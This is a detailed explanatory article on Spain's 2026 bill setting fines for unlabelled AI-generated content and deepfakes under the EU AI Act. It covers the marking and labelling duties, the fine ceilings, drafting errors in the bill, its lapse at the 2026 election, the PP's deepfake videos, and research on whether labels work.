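# Óscar López's bill to fine unlabelled AI-generated content and deepfakes in Spain

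## What the bill does and which content must be labelled

Spain's organic bill for the good use and governance of artificial intelligence sets national penalties for breaches of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Óscar López, Spain's minister for digital transformation, won cabinet approval for the bill on 26 May 2026, and the cabinet sent it to the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. The bill makes failure to label certain AI-generated or manipulated content a serious offence, the middle of three classes. The best-known example of such content is the deepfake, a synthetic image, recording or video that passes for a real one.

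Little of the bill concerns labelling. The Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026) has 41 articles in five chapters. They name the authorities that will supervise AI in Spain, set rules for supervised test environments, require central government bodies to register the AI systems they use, and list offences and fines. The bill does not itself define the content that needs a label. Article 2 adopts the AI Act's definitions, and in the preamble the government undertakes to add no requirements to the European ones. Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets the transparency duties, therefore determines what Spain would fine.

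### Why a European law needs a Spanish one

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in Spain directly. But Article 99(1), most recently reworded by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires each member state to set its own rules on penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Act fixes the maximum fines, and each state must choose the authority that imposes them and the procedure it follows.

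The government needs an act of parliament, not just a decree, to impose fines for unlabelled AI content. Ley 40/2015 (the statute on how Spanish public authorities operate) allows an authority to punish only under an act that defines the offences, the penalties and the procedure, as López's department, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, explained in *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). Until parliament passes the bill, the duty to label exists in Spain, but Spanish law sets no fine for breaching it. The bill would also put AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, in charge of systems that fall under Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

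### Marking: what providers must do

Article 50 sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that develops and releases an image generator is its provider, and an advertising agency that uses the generator to make a campaign is a deployer. A firm that builds a generator and makes deepfakes with it has both sets of duties.

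Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text to mark the output with a machine-readable signal and ensure that software can detect it as artificial. The signal could be a watermark spread through an image's pixels or a signed record in the file's metadata, and it need not be visible to people. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, with some allowance for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

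According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty covers providers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside it, although unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use does not on its own bring a foreign provider under the rule. Releasing a system as open source does not exempt its provider. A company that retrains somebody else's generator and launches it under its own name also becomes a provider.

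The European Commission's question-and-answer document *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists output that needs no marking: source code, short strings of characters, output that passes only between machines, and intermediate material in closed production environments such as film-making, where only the final product counts. Article 50(2) itself exempts systems that merely assist with standard editing and systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The exemption would presumably cover correcting a photograph's exposure but not putting a different person into it.

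### Labelling: what deployers must do

Labelling is the notice that people can see or hear, and under Article 50(4) it is the deployer's job. It applies to deepfakes and to some text. (Article 50 also obliges providers of chatbots to let people know that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and deployers of emotion-recognition or biometric-categorisation systems to inform the people exposed to them.)

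A deepfake (*ultrasuplantación* in the Spanish legal text) is a picture, sound recording or video that AI has generated or altered, that looks or sounds like existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and that somebody would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission breaks this into three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The content closely resembles its subject.
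- The subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed.
- The content could mislead somebody about whether it is authentic or truthful.

For the last of these, deployers may consider the context and what the intended audience expects. Cinema audiences do not mistake special effects for documentary footage, so ordinary effects are unlikely to count.

The second condition is broader than the wording of the AI Act, which mentions only "existing" persons and things. The Commission's guidelines allow a photorealistic portrait of a person who never existed to count as a deepfake. This may well be sensible, since an invented eyewitness can mislead people as effectively as a real one. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the AI Act means. Under Spanish law, legislators are expected to define an offence before anyone is punished for it,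 so a company fined over an invented face would have a respectable argument in court.

Text needs a label only if a deployer publishes it, it informs the public, and it concerns a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets public interest broadly, to include elections, the courts, public health, consumer safety and cultural developments that people might debate. Even so, much AI output needs no visible label. Examples include an obvious cartoon, which is not a deepfake, and a chatbot's draft of a private letter, which is not published.

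Article 50(5) requires the notice to be clear and distinguishable, meet accessibility requirements, and reach people no later than their first exposure to the content. People must be able to perceive it without special tools or extra steps, which would seem to rule out a disclosure that viewers find only by opening a menu. For the same reason, a deployer cannot rely on the provider's marking. The deployer of a video with no visible or audible notice is in breach even if the video has a flawless watermark.

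### The exceptions to labelling

Published AI-generated text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Human review means that somebody with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text. Editorial control means that somebody such as an editor-in-chief can change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Running a spell-checker does not count as either. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Deepfakes have no equivalent exception.

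The labelling duty does not apply where the law authorises using the system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute criminal offences. The same exception applies to providers' duty to mark content.

**Art and satire.** If a deepfake forms part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. This lighter duty applies only when the nature of the work is evident. A sketch that is obviously a joke in a comedy programme may not be obvious as one in a ten-second clip.

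People who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity have no labelling duty. The European Commission expressly includes individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media, and audience size is not part of its test. The exception does not cover people who regularly benefit economically from the activity or have some other professional, business or freelance involvement in it. The provider of the AI system must still mark the output, even when the use is personal.

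### One video, three makers

Suppose someone uses a commercial video generator to make a realistic clip of a real party leader announcing her withdrawal from an election, when she has said no such thing. The clip is a deepfake on any reading of the definition. The generator's provider must mark it regardless of who typed the prompt, but whether anyone must also label it depends on who made it.

The bill borrows the AI Act's scope along with its definitions, so a private individual who makes the clip for fun and posts it on a personal account does not have to label it and could not commit the Spanish labelling offence, even if two million people watch it. Someone who earns a regular income from such clips becomes a deployer and must label them. Other laws, such as defamation law, apply in both cases.

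A company that uses the clip in an advertisement is a deployer and must label it from the moment people are first exposed to it. Its employees are not separate deployers, so the duty falls on the company. If the company commissioned an advertising agency and had no say in whether or how the agency used AI, the agency is the deployer. The European Commission also treats a foreign deployer as covered when it directs the content at the EU or posts a deepfake on the open internet. A labelled advertisement can still be unlawful, because compliance with Article 50 is no defence under other rules.

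A newspaper that generates the clip itself, for example to illustrate an article about disinformation, must also label it. This applies even if an editor has checked every frame, because the exception for editorial review covers only text. The paper could publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor had reviewed its substance and the paper took responsibility for it.

If the newspaper instead finds the joker's clip online and republishes it, the newspaper is not the deployer, because it did not use the AI system. The Commission discusses a very similar case, in which a broadcaster shows a deepfake made by a private person. It concludes that showing the clip does not make the broadcaster a deployer, though other laws or professional codes may require a label. Social networks that only carry other people's content are not deployers under the AI Act either. The Commission "strongly"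 encourages them to preserve marks and labels, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may require more of them.

The joker's clip can therefore go from a private account to a social network and then to the evening news without a label, and without anyone breaching Article 50(4). The only protection Article 50 guarantees during this process is the provider's machine-readable mark, provided the mark isn't lost or removed.

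### When the duties began, and where the bill stands

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 50 and its labelling duty for deployers began to apply only on 2 August 2026. Content generated before then does not have to be labelled retroactively, although the Commission encourages deployers to do so where they can.

Marking started in two stages because the 2026 amendment gave existing systems more time. Under the new Article 111(4), which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, providers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Newer systems had to mark their output from the start. The extension, which has now ended, covered only marking, so for four months a deployer could be required to put a visible label on a video that the generator's provider did not yet have to mark. The amendment also bans, from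 2 December, AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and labelling such an image does not make it legal. The ban is subject to conditions on what providers could foresee and prevent.

The Spanish bill has moved more slowly. The cabinet approved a first version, the 2025 draft, on 11 March 2025 and took public comments until 26 March. It approved the present text more than a year later, on 26 May 2026. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, the measures on the state's own use of AI were added at the request of many commenters. On 8 June the Bureau of Congress, which manages the chamber's business, referred the bill to the Committee on Economy, Trade and Digital Transformation. The official text appeared on 12 June, and the first deadline for amendments was 30 June.

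In August 2026 the bill was still going through parliament, according to a legislative dossier with the same title from the documentation department of the Congreso de los Diputados. So the European labelling duty had begun to apply before Spain had its penalties in place. Bills in France and Ireland were also still going through parliament, while Germany had enacted its implementing law on 28 July, only days before the deadline.

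Three provisions of the Spanish bill are organic law, which under Spain's constitution requires an absolute majority in Congress (176 of 350 seats), and the rest is ordinary law. The version in Congress would take effect the day after its publication in the official gazette, with no transitional period for companies that have yet to start labelling. The only exception is a change to the electoral law, which must wait for a reform of AESIA.

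## How failure to label becomes a serious offence, and what it costs

Under Article 17.1(b) of the bill, the provider of an AI system commits a serious offence if it fails to mark the system's synthetic audio, images, video or text as artificial. Under Article 21.1(b), a deployer commits one if it does not disclose that a deepfake is artificial, or that a text informing the public on a matter of public interest was generated by AI. In the text that the Congreso de los Diputados published on 12 June 2026, Article 30.1(c) caps the fine for any serious offence at €7.5 million or, for a company, 1% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year if that is higher.

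The bill defines both offences as breaching a provision of the AI Act, which it names and briefly describes. The Act's exceptions therefore apply even where the bill does not repeat them. For example, Article 21.1(b) of the bill does not mention editorial review, but a newspaper that publishes a properly reviewed AI text does not breach Article 50(4) of the Act and so commits no offence.

Labels must also meet the European standard in Article 50(5). A label that viewers first see in the closing credits comes too late, and the deployer commits the same serious offence as if it had used no label. According to the preamble, the serious class covers the "most relevant" transparency breaches, but under the bill's articles every breach of Article 50(4) is serious. The only minor offence specific to deployers concerns biometric identification in criminal investigations. A flawed label can therefore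 lead to a smaller fine than a missing one, but it is still a serious offence.

### The ceilings, in 2025 and now

The percentages in this table apply only to companies, and generally only when they give more than the fixed sum.

| Class of offence | Example | 2026 bill: maximum | 2025 draft: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious (prohibited practice) | Using AI to manipulate people subliminally | €35 million or 7% | €7.5–35 million or 2–7% |
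| Very serious (other) | Not reporting a serious incident with a high-risk system | €15 million or 3% | €7.5–15 million or 2–3% |
| Serious | Not labelling a deepfake | €7.5 million or 1% | €500,001–7.5 million or 1–2% |
| Minor | Giving an authority incomplete information | €500,000 or 0.5% | €6,000–500,000 or 0.5–1% |

For a serious offence, 1% of a company's turnover exceeds the fixed maximum once that turnover passes €750 million. An offender that is not a company, which would presumably include most political parties, faces the fixed maximum however large its budget.

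The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's 2025 draft, *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, was harsher on large companies. It set both minimum and maximum fines, whereas the 2026 bill sets only maximums. The draft also treated a second serious offence of the same kind within two years as very serious. In the 2026 bill, repetition is only one of the factors that can raise the fine.

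Small firms benefit less clearly from the change. The 2025 draft allowed the authority to close a case against a small or medium-sized firm without a fine if the firm corrected a serious offence and compensated any victims. The 2026 bill allows something similar for firms of every size, but only for minor offences. A small firm that forgets a label can therefore no longer count on avoiding a fine by adding one later.

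### The €35 million figure

Many news reports, including Reuters' *Spain to impose massive fines for not labelling AI-generated content* (2025), gave a much higher maximum of €35 million or 7% of global turnover. This was wrong even under the 2025 draft, which reserved that maximum for prohibited practices.

Reuters correctly called the failure to label a "serious offence" but attached the €35 million fine for a very serious one. The correct range was available the same day, 11 March 2025, in a press release from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública. *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025) gave €500,000 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% of turnover, for serious offences. López gave the same range in euros when asked. The mistake is easy to understand, though, because the press release discusses unlabelled deepfakes in a later paragraph than the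 range and does not repeat the sum there. The €35 million figure appears earlier, under prohibited practices.

### May Spain set a lower ceiling than the AI Act?

Article 99(4) of the AI Act caps fines for breaches of Article 50 at €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Spain's fixed sum is half the Act's, and its percentage is a third.

The government may have dropped the old 2% ceiling because the bill puts different kinds of breach into a single class. In the 2025 draft, giving authorities misleading information was normally a minor offence. The 2026 bill makes it a serious one, alongside unlabelled deepfakes, and all serious offences share a ceiling. Article 99(5) of the AI Act caps fines for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information at €7.5 million or 1%, so a 2% ceiling would have exceeded the European limit. The preamble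 does not give this reason. It says only that the bill's ceilings match the thresholds in Article 99, but the ceiling for labelling does not match.

It is debatable whether Spain may do this. In Spain's favour, a fine of €7.5 million is within the AI Act's limit of "up to" €15 million, the Act sets no minimum fine for labelling failures, and Article 99(1) leaves the rules on penalties to the member states.

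The argument against seems somewhat stronger. The AI Act's recitals present the common upper limits as a way to harmonise penalties, which they would not do very well if every country could set a lower maximum. The maximum fine for a large company in Spain would also be a third of what it might face elsewhere for the same video. Spain could reply that its fines only need to be dissuasive in practice, and €20 million may well dissuade a company whose campaign cost a fraction of that.

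Until the Court of Justice of the EU settled the question, a Spanish authority would presumably have to keep its fines within the Spanish ceiling, because that is the maximum the offender could have foreseen.

### Two worked examples

A company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion that ran an advertisement containing an unlabelled deepfake could be fined up to €20 million, because the ceiling is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling would be €60 million at the AI Act's 3% rate and €140 million at the 7% rate for prohibited practices. The 2025 draft would have set the fine between €20 million and €40 million, so the company's maximum fine now equals its minimum under that draft.

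The company can reduce the fine further under Article 40, by 25% for admitting liability and another 25% for paying before the final decision. Together, these reductions would cut a proposed fine of €20 million to €10 million. In return, the company must give up any administrative appeal against the fine, and it must repay the discount if it later challenges the fine in court. The 2025 draft offered two reductions of 20% each, or 25% each for small and medium-sized firms.

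For small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, Article 30.8 allows the authority to use whichever figure is *lower*. If a small video studio with a turnover of €4 million made the same mistake, the ceiling would be 1% of its turnover, or €40,000, and both reductions would bring that down to €20,000. At the AI Act's 3%, the ceiling would be €120,000.

Without this rule the studio could in theory face a fine of €7.5 million, nearly twice its annual turnover. The bill refers to Article 99(6) of the AI Act, which makes the lower figure the ceiling for such firms. An authority that insisted on the higher figure would therefore probably lose in court, even though the Spanish wording, that the fine "may" be set at the lower figure, sounds optional.

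The 2026 bill leaves unclear whose turnover sets the ceiling when a company belongs to a group. It mentions only the company's own turnover, whereas the 2025 draft expressly used the whole group's, so that a large company could not shrink its fine by acting through a small subsidiary. If the €2 billion company made its advertisement through a subsidiary with €4 million in sales, the ceiling could be €20 million if the group's turnover counts, or €7.5 million if only the subsidiary's does. It should not be €40,000, the figure for a small firm, because the EU definition of a small firm, which the bill adopts, generally takes the parent company into account. It would still have been better to keep the 2025 wording.

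### What sets the actual fine

These are maximums, and most fines should be well below them. Article 31 requires the authority to keep the fine in proportion to the offence. It must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how badly. It must also consider whether the offender acted intentionally, what safeguards it had in place, whether it reported the breach itself and what it did to limit the harm. The offender's size and market share, any money it made or saved through the breach, and any earlier fines also count.

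An advertising agency would have a good case for a small fine if it checked every clip for a label, missed one, reported the mistake and corrected it the same afternoon, but not if it left the label off to avoid spoiling the effect and kept running the clip after complaints.

The bill does not weight these factors or set a starting amount or a minimum, so the fine for a serious offence could be anything from a token sum to €7.5 million or more. This lets the authority be lenient with honest mistakes, but companies will have little idea what fine to expect for an unlabelled deepfake until there are decisions to compare.

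An offender who pays the fine but leaves the video online without a label can face further fines under Article 30.4, which are meant to force compliance. Each can be up to 10% of the original, or €2 million on a fine of €20 million. The authority must allow at least a month to comply before imposing the first, and can repeat them for as long as the breach continues. AESIA also publishes the penalties, naming companies but not individuals.

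The authority has three years to act on a serious offence, compared with one year for a minor offence and five for a very serious one. The period normally starts on the day of the offence, but for a continuing offence it starts when the conduct ends. An unlabelled deepfake that stays on a company's website for two years looks like a continuing offence, so the three years would start only when the company labelled it or took it down. The company would no doubt argue that the offence was complete on the day of publication. If the authority opens proceedings and the company knows of them, the period stops running. It starts again if the case then stalls for more than a month through no fault of the company.

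### Public bodies get a warning

A ministry, town council or other public body that publishes an unlabelled deepfake commits the same offence but is not fined. Instead, under Article 39, the authority declares the offence, issues a formal warning and can order the body to correct it. Article 99(8) of the AI Act lets each country decide to what extent its public authorities can be fined. The usual justification for exempting them is that a fine would only move taxpayers' money from one public account to another.

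This is reasonable up to a point, but it makes the rule weakest against the state's own communications. A public broadcaster would probably get a warning for a clip that could cost a private competitor millions. Under the 2025 draft, if senior officials had ignored technical reports or earlier demands, the decision would at least have reprimanded the holder of the post and been published in the official gazette. The 2026 bill allows the authority to note that the body ignored earlier warnings, but "without individualising personal responsibilities". Employees can still be disciplined under the ordinary rules.

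### A wrong number in the marking offence

Article 17.1(b), the offence for providers, appears to contain a typing error. It describes the duty to mark synthetic content but cites paragraphs 1 and 5 of Article 50. The marking duty is in paragraph 2, while paragraph 1 is about telling people that they are talking to a machine.

The bill's reference to paragraph 1 instead of paragraph 2 matters more than it would in most laws, because Spanish law must define an offence before an authority can punish it. This principle from criminal law, *tipicidad*, also stops the authority from extending the definition to similar conduct. A provider accused of not marking its images could therefore argue that the bill punishes breaches of paragraphs 1 and 5, that the provider has breached neither, and that reading "1" as "2" extends the offence to the provider's disadvantage.

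AESIA could reasonably answer that the article describes the marking duty in plain words, so no provider could honestly claim not to know what was forbidden. The wrong reference also looks like a drafting slip. Article 16.1(c) of the 2025 draft from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública correctly referred to paragraphs 2 and 5. The wrong reference in the 2026 text is identical to the one in the line above it, on chatbots. The bill makes another referencing error elsewhere, citing Article 39 for the rules on corporate successors, which are in Article 41.

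AESIA would probably win this argument, but with millions of euros at stake, a provider would have good reason to litigate. Congress can prevent this needless dispute by changing one digit. The deployers' offence does not have this defect, because Article 21.1(b) correctly refers to paragraphs 4 and 5.

### Banned sexual deepfakes are missing from the list

Spain proposed the EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent, according to *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), a statement from La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office. Spain made the proposal in January, after Grok, the assistant on the social network X, produced nude images of women and children. On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to this ban and to another on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

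A company that used such a system to make a sexual video of the party leader in the earlier example could therefore be fined up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, the AI Act's maximum for prohibited practices.

The Spanish bill does not yet impose that fine. Article 14 makes it a very serious offence to engage in the practices originally banned by the AI Act, listed in letters (a) to (h) of Article 5(1), but it does not mention the new bans, although the cabinet approved the bill 19 days after the agreement. The government did foresee that the EU might ban more practices, and Article 5.9 of the bill puts AESIA in charge of supervising any new ones until the cabinet chooses another authority. But that power does not create an offence, and *tipicidad* is a bigger obstacle here than with the wrong paragraph number, because Article 14 does not describe the newly banned conduct at all.

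The 2026 bill also drops the 2025 draft's catch-all clause, which made any other breach of an operator's duties under the AI Act at least a minor offence. If parliament passed the text unchanged, Spain could fine a company for failing to label a sexual deepfake but not for using a banned system to make it. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €20 million instead of €140 million.

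Criminal law may cover part of the gap. According to La Moncloa, a separate bill on protecting minors online, also before Congress in May, would make sexual deepfakes a crime. If the facts might amount to a crime, AESIA would have to pass the case to the courts and suspend its own proceedings until the courts had finished.

Germany seems to have avoided the problem. Its implementing law already takes account of the European changes, according to the August dossier from the Congreso de los Diputados. Spain could fix it with a short amendment that adds the new prohibitions to Article 14.

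## López's case that deepfakes threaten democracy

On 5 October 2026 the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called a general election for 29 November. In Spain, dissolving parliament ends nearly all unfinished legislation. Only regional proposals and citizens' initiatives survived, according to Europa Press' *Herencia para el nuevo Congreso* (2026). The AI bill was still in Congress in August, so it has lapsed and Congress will not correct its text. The next government will have to resubmit the bill or write another, because the AI Act still requires Spain to set penalties.

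López's reasons for the labelling offence will matter to that decision. The election campaign tested them in October, when the main opposition party published a video of AI copies of well-known Socialists making confessions that the real people had never made.

### The argument

López gave his reasons on 11 March 2025, at the press conference on the 2025 draft. He said AI is a powerful tool that can help scientists study cancer or be used to "spread hoaxes and lies, sow hatred and attack our democracy", according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital. He argued that anyone can be impersonated and that a false image can hurt a private person as well as a democracy, so citizens have a right to know when an image is artificial.

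The lies and hatred López warns about might justify banning some deepfakes, but he asks only that they be labelled. He seems to assume that a fake does little harm once people know it is fake.

He had already made parts of this case in October 2024, when he told a conference on disinformation that the government must create the conditions for citizens to enjoy the right to truthful information, which Article 20 of the Spanish constitution protects. AI was a small part of that speech, judging by the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Óscar López* (2024). He mentioned doctored images and fake news as risks of AI "in the wrong hands", but spent longer on a public register of media ownership, protection for journalists' sources, €100 million in aid for the media and compulsory election debates.

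On 25 February 2025 López called European law "a great shield that protects us all", the Catalan newspaper Segre reported. This shield consists of the Digital Services Act for platforms, the European Media Freedom Act for the press, and the AI Act. He also wrongly claimed that the AI Act already prohibited the use of deepfakes, although his next sentence correctly described a duty to identify them. He added that the aim was for nobody's image to be used "in any context that is not real". Labelling can't achieve that, because a labelled deepfake still puts a real person in an unreal context.

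In May 2025, López spoke at the launch of a report on journalists' use of AI. He appealed to those who defend the difference "between data and hoaxes" (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025) and argued that democracy depends on independent journalism.

By 2026 López was putting less emphasis on the threat to democracy. When the cabinet approved the bill in May, he presented it as proof of Spain's leadership in trustworthy AI. He listed its core elements as transparent algorithms, the responsibility of AI executives and the protection of minors, according to Ara's *The Spanish government gives the green light to the law* (2026). He also contrasted the Pope's concern for human rights with the outlook of "techno-oligarchs". In September he said people should not fear innovation, El Plural reported in *Óscar López pone límites a la IA pero pide no tenerle miedo* (2026). The January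 scandal over Grok's sexual images may explain part of the change, since it gave him a less partisan example of what deepfakes can do.

### The Partido Popular's videos

López told reporters in March 2025 that the subject was "topical", but didn't say why. Crónica Económica took this as a clear reference to AI videos by the Partido Popular (PP), the conservative main opposition party.

The PP had published two deepfake videos within days. "The Island of Corruption" parodied a television dating show and had Sánchez lounging shirtless on a beach. His fellow contestants included his wife, Begoña Gómez, the former minister José Luis Ábalos and the speaker of Congress, some with "statuesque bodies", as Ara's *PP's problems with the Dominican Republic over video of Sánchez in swimsuit* put it. The Dominican Republic complained loudest, objecting to the use of its image and national symbols. Spain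 in English (2025) reported that the PP apologised and deleted the video, and that Sánchez also apologised to the Dominicans. The other video, for International Women's Day, showed a fake Sánchez and a fake Ábalos with a catalogue of women.

The October 2026 video was harsher. It recreated the faces and voices of six Socialist figures, including Gómez and the former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, and had them "confess". The fake Gómez said she owed her university chair to her husband, according to EITB's *Begoña Gómez lleva a tribunales el vídeo que el PP hizo* (2026). The PP did not apologise this time. Its spokesman Borja Sémper defended the video's "originality", Barrionuevo reported in *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE con confesiones fabricadas* (2026). The party justified the video as criticism of Sánchez's "hypocrisy".

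Sánchez confirmed on 28 October that Gómez had filed a complaint over the use of her image. His party, the PSOE, complained to the Central Electoral Board, which oversees Spanish elections. The Board dismissed the party's complaint on 19 November, according to El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026), four weeks after the video appeared and ten days before the vote. The Board applies electoral law, so its decision does not settle whether the video complied with the AI Act.

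### Would the labelling duty cover them?

A political party that makes a video with AI is a deployer, because campaigning is not a personal activity. The 2025 videos came out 17 months before the labelling duty began, so the PP could not have breached it. The October 2026 video came out after the duty began, but Spain had no fine to impose.

"The Island of Corruption", the best-known of the videos behind López's remarks, might not have needed a label under the rule he was defending, even as it stands today. Few viewers can have believed that the prime minister had joined a dating show with several people from a corruption scandal.

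The October video is a closer case because it shows real people talking to a camera, a format that is much easier to believe. The PP could reply that nobody expects Socialists to confess in an opposition campaign video. That argument is decent while the video stays on the PP's own account, but weaker once somebody forwards a ten-second clip of Gómez on WhatsApp.

If the video does count as a deepfake, the satire exception would at most have let the PP use a more discreet notice. The PP could have shown Gómez saying exactly the same words and met its duty under Article 50(4) by adding a line of text to the screen.

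A party could also avoid the duty by reposting a deepfake that a supporter had made at home for fun, just as a newspaper can republish the joker's clip. If the party had asked for the deepfake, AESIA could argue that the supporter was working under the party's authority, but it would have to prove that the party had asked.

The labelling rule is weakest against the people López has most reason to fear, those who make deepfakes to deceive voters. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Someone who makes a recording like that wants people to believe it, so they won't label it, and the authorities can't fine them without finding them. The rule works better against parties that post under their own names, because they are easy to find and have reputations to protect.

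### Consent instead of disclosure

Another government bill came closer to what López promised in February 2025. On 7 July 2026 the cabinet sent Congress a reform of the law on honour and one's own image. The bill treated the use of AI-manipulated images or voices without express consent as illegitimate, according to Libertad Digital's *El Gobierno envía al Congreso la ley que regula los 'true crime'* (2026). The justice minister, Félix Bolaños, said the aim was to "give back power" to people over their own image, Europa Press reported in *El Gobierno envía al Congreso la reforma del Derecho al Honor* (2026).

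The AI bill would have required the PP to tell viewers that Gómez's confession in the video was artificial. The honour bill would have required her consent, which a label would not replace. Nor does consent replace a label. If an actor licenses her face to an advertiser, the advertiser must still label a deepfake of her.

Requiring consent protects private people better than requiring labels, because a label does little for someone whose face appears in a humiliating fake. But a strict consent rule would severely restrict political satire, since politicians rarely agree to be mocked. Spain's 1982 law on honour allows caricatures of public figures in line with social custom, and any consent rule for deepfakes needs an exception at least as broad.

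The honour bill also lapsed with the dissolution, as did the bill on protecting minors online, which would have made sexual deepfakes a crime. elDiario.es' *Decenas de leyes en el aire por el adelanto electoral* (2026) listed the protection of minors on social networks among the bills lost. Spain went into the election without any of the three laws the government had proposed against deepfakes.

### Who decides what counts as a joke

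The opposition might reasonably distrust the labelling offence. López had recently become leader of the Madrid Socialists when he presented the 2025 draft, within days of two opposition videos mocking his prime minister, and he called the subject topical. AESIA, the agency that would enforce the rule, is attached to his ministry. It would have to decide, possibly during a campaign, whether an opposition party's satire was "evidently" satire, and it could fine the party if it decided otherwise.

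The threat of fines could deter satire even if no fine is ever imposed. A careful party lawyer would recommend putting a large label on everything, which can spoil a joke, or dropping the sketch. Small satirical publications have even more reason to be careful, since they can't afford to litigate over the meaning of "evidently". López can hardly dismiss this concern, because the constitutional article he cites for the right to truthful information also protects freedom of expression.

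The charge that López invented the offence to punish the PP is hard to sustain. The EU adopted the labelling duty in 2024, before either video, and it binds the PSOE as much as the PP. López was also talking about deepfakes on 25 February 2025, about a week before "The Island of Corruption" appeared. The rule does not ban satire or require anyone's permission for it.

The objection about AESIA is much stronger, and the government evidently accepts that the agency is not yet independent enough to supervise AI in elections. The 2025 draft gave that job to the Central Electoral Board, which no minister controls because its members are eight Supreme Court judges, chosen by lot, and five professors. The 2026 text gives it to AESIA, but only after a further law has secured the agency's independence.

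However, this safeguard seems not to cover campaign deepfakes. It applies to systems intended to influence elections or voters, which the AI Act regulates as high-risk. Labelling is separate, and the bill puts AESIA in charge of it from the day the bill takes effect. AESIA, an agency under the minister, could therefore have fined the PP over a campaign video before the reform meant to make the agency fit for election work. A new bill should delay labelling cases against political parties until after that reform, or leave them to the Board.

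### Do deepfakes persuade people, and do labels help?

López's argument also depends on how audiences respond to deepfakes. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, tested this on 5,750 Americans. They made deepfakes of the US senator Elizabeth Warren in scandals that never happened, and presented the same scandals to other participants as audio or text. Somewhat less than half of those who saw the videos believed them, and the audio and text versions were about as convincing.

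This evidence supports López's claim that deepfakes can deceive voters, but not the idea that they are a uniquely dangerous way to do it. The experiments predate current video tools, so they may understate what a good fake can do today. They also measured beliefs shortly after exposure, and a person can believe in a scandal without changing their vote. The liberal party lost in the Slovak case, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss.

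The evidence on labels gives López less support. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, each with fewer than 300 participants. Participants watched a deepfake of somebody confessing to wrongdoing, and some were warned that the video was fake. Many who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt. The samples are small, but the set-up closely resembles the PP's October video. If the result holds in politics, a labelled confession could still have hurt Gómez.

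Labels seem to have even less effect on persuasive text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. A label on political text therefore offers little protection against manipulation, though this isn't necessarily a failure, since AI authorship doesn't make a good argument worse.

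Labels can also reduce trust in accurate material. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports tests of news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and less worth sharing, even when the headlines were true. Labelling a headline false had about three times the effect. Newspapers that use AI carefully therefore have a reason to use the exception for editorial review and leave the label off.

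Another risk is that viewers who get used to labels will treat unlabelled videos as genuine, even though many deepfakes can legally circulate without a label.

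## Whether the labelling duty can be enforced

The more often deployers ignore the labelling rule, the more fakes viewers will mistake for genuine footage. Spain currently has no way to fine these deployers because the bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved, but the next government may well reuse the bill's enforcement procedure.

### From complaint to fine

Suppose the 2026 text had become law, and the clip of the party leader withdrawing from an election appeared on a social network a week before the vote. The clip had no label, and the account that posted it was anonymous.

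Under Article 9 of the text published by the Congreso de los Diputados, anyone with reason to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to AESIA. The agency can then ask for more information, inspect, require a correction, open penalty proceedings or close the complaint, giving reasons. It can also act without a complaint. Employees who report their own employer get whistleblower protection, and they may be AESIA's best witnesses because they know which tool their employer used. Filing a complaint does not make someone a party to the proceedings, and Article 9 sets no deadline for AESIA to decide whether to open them.

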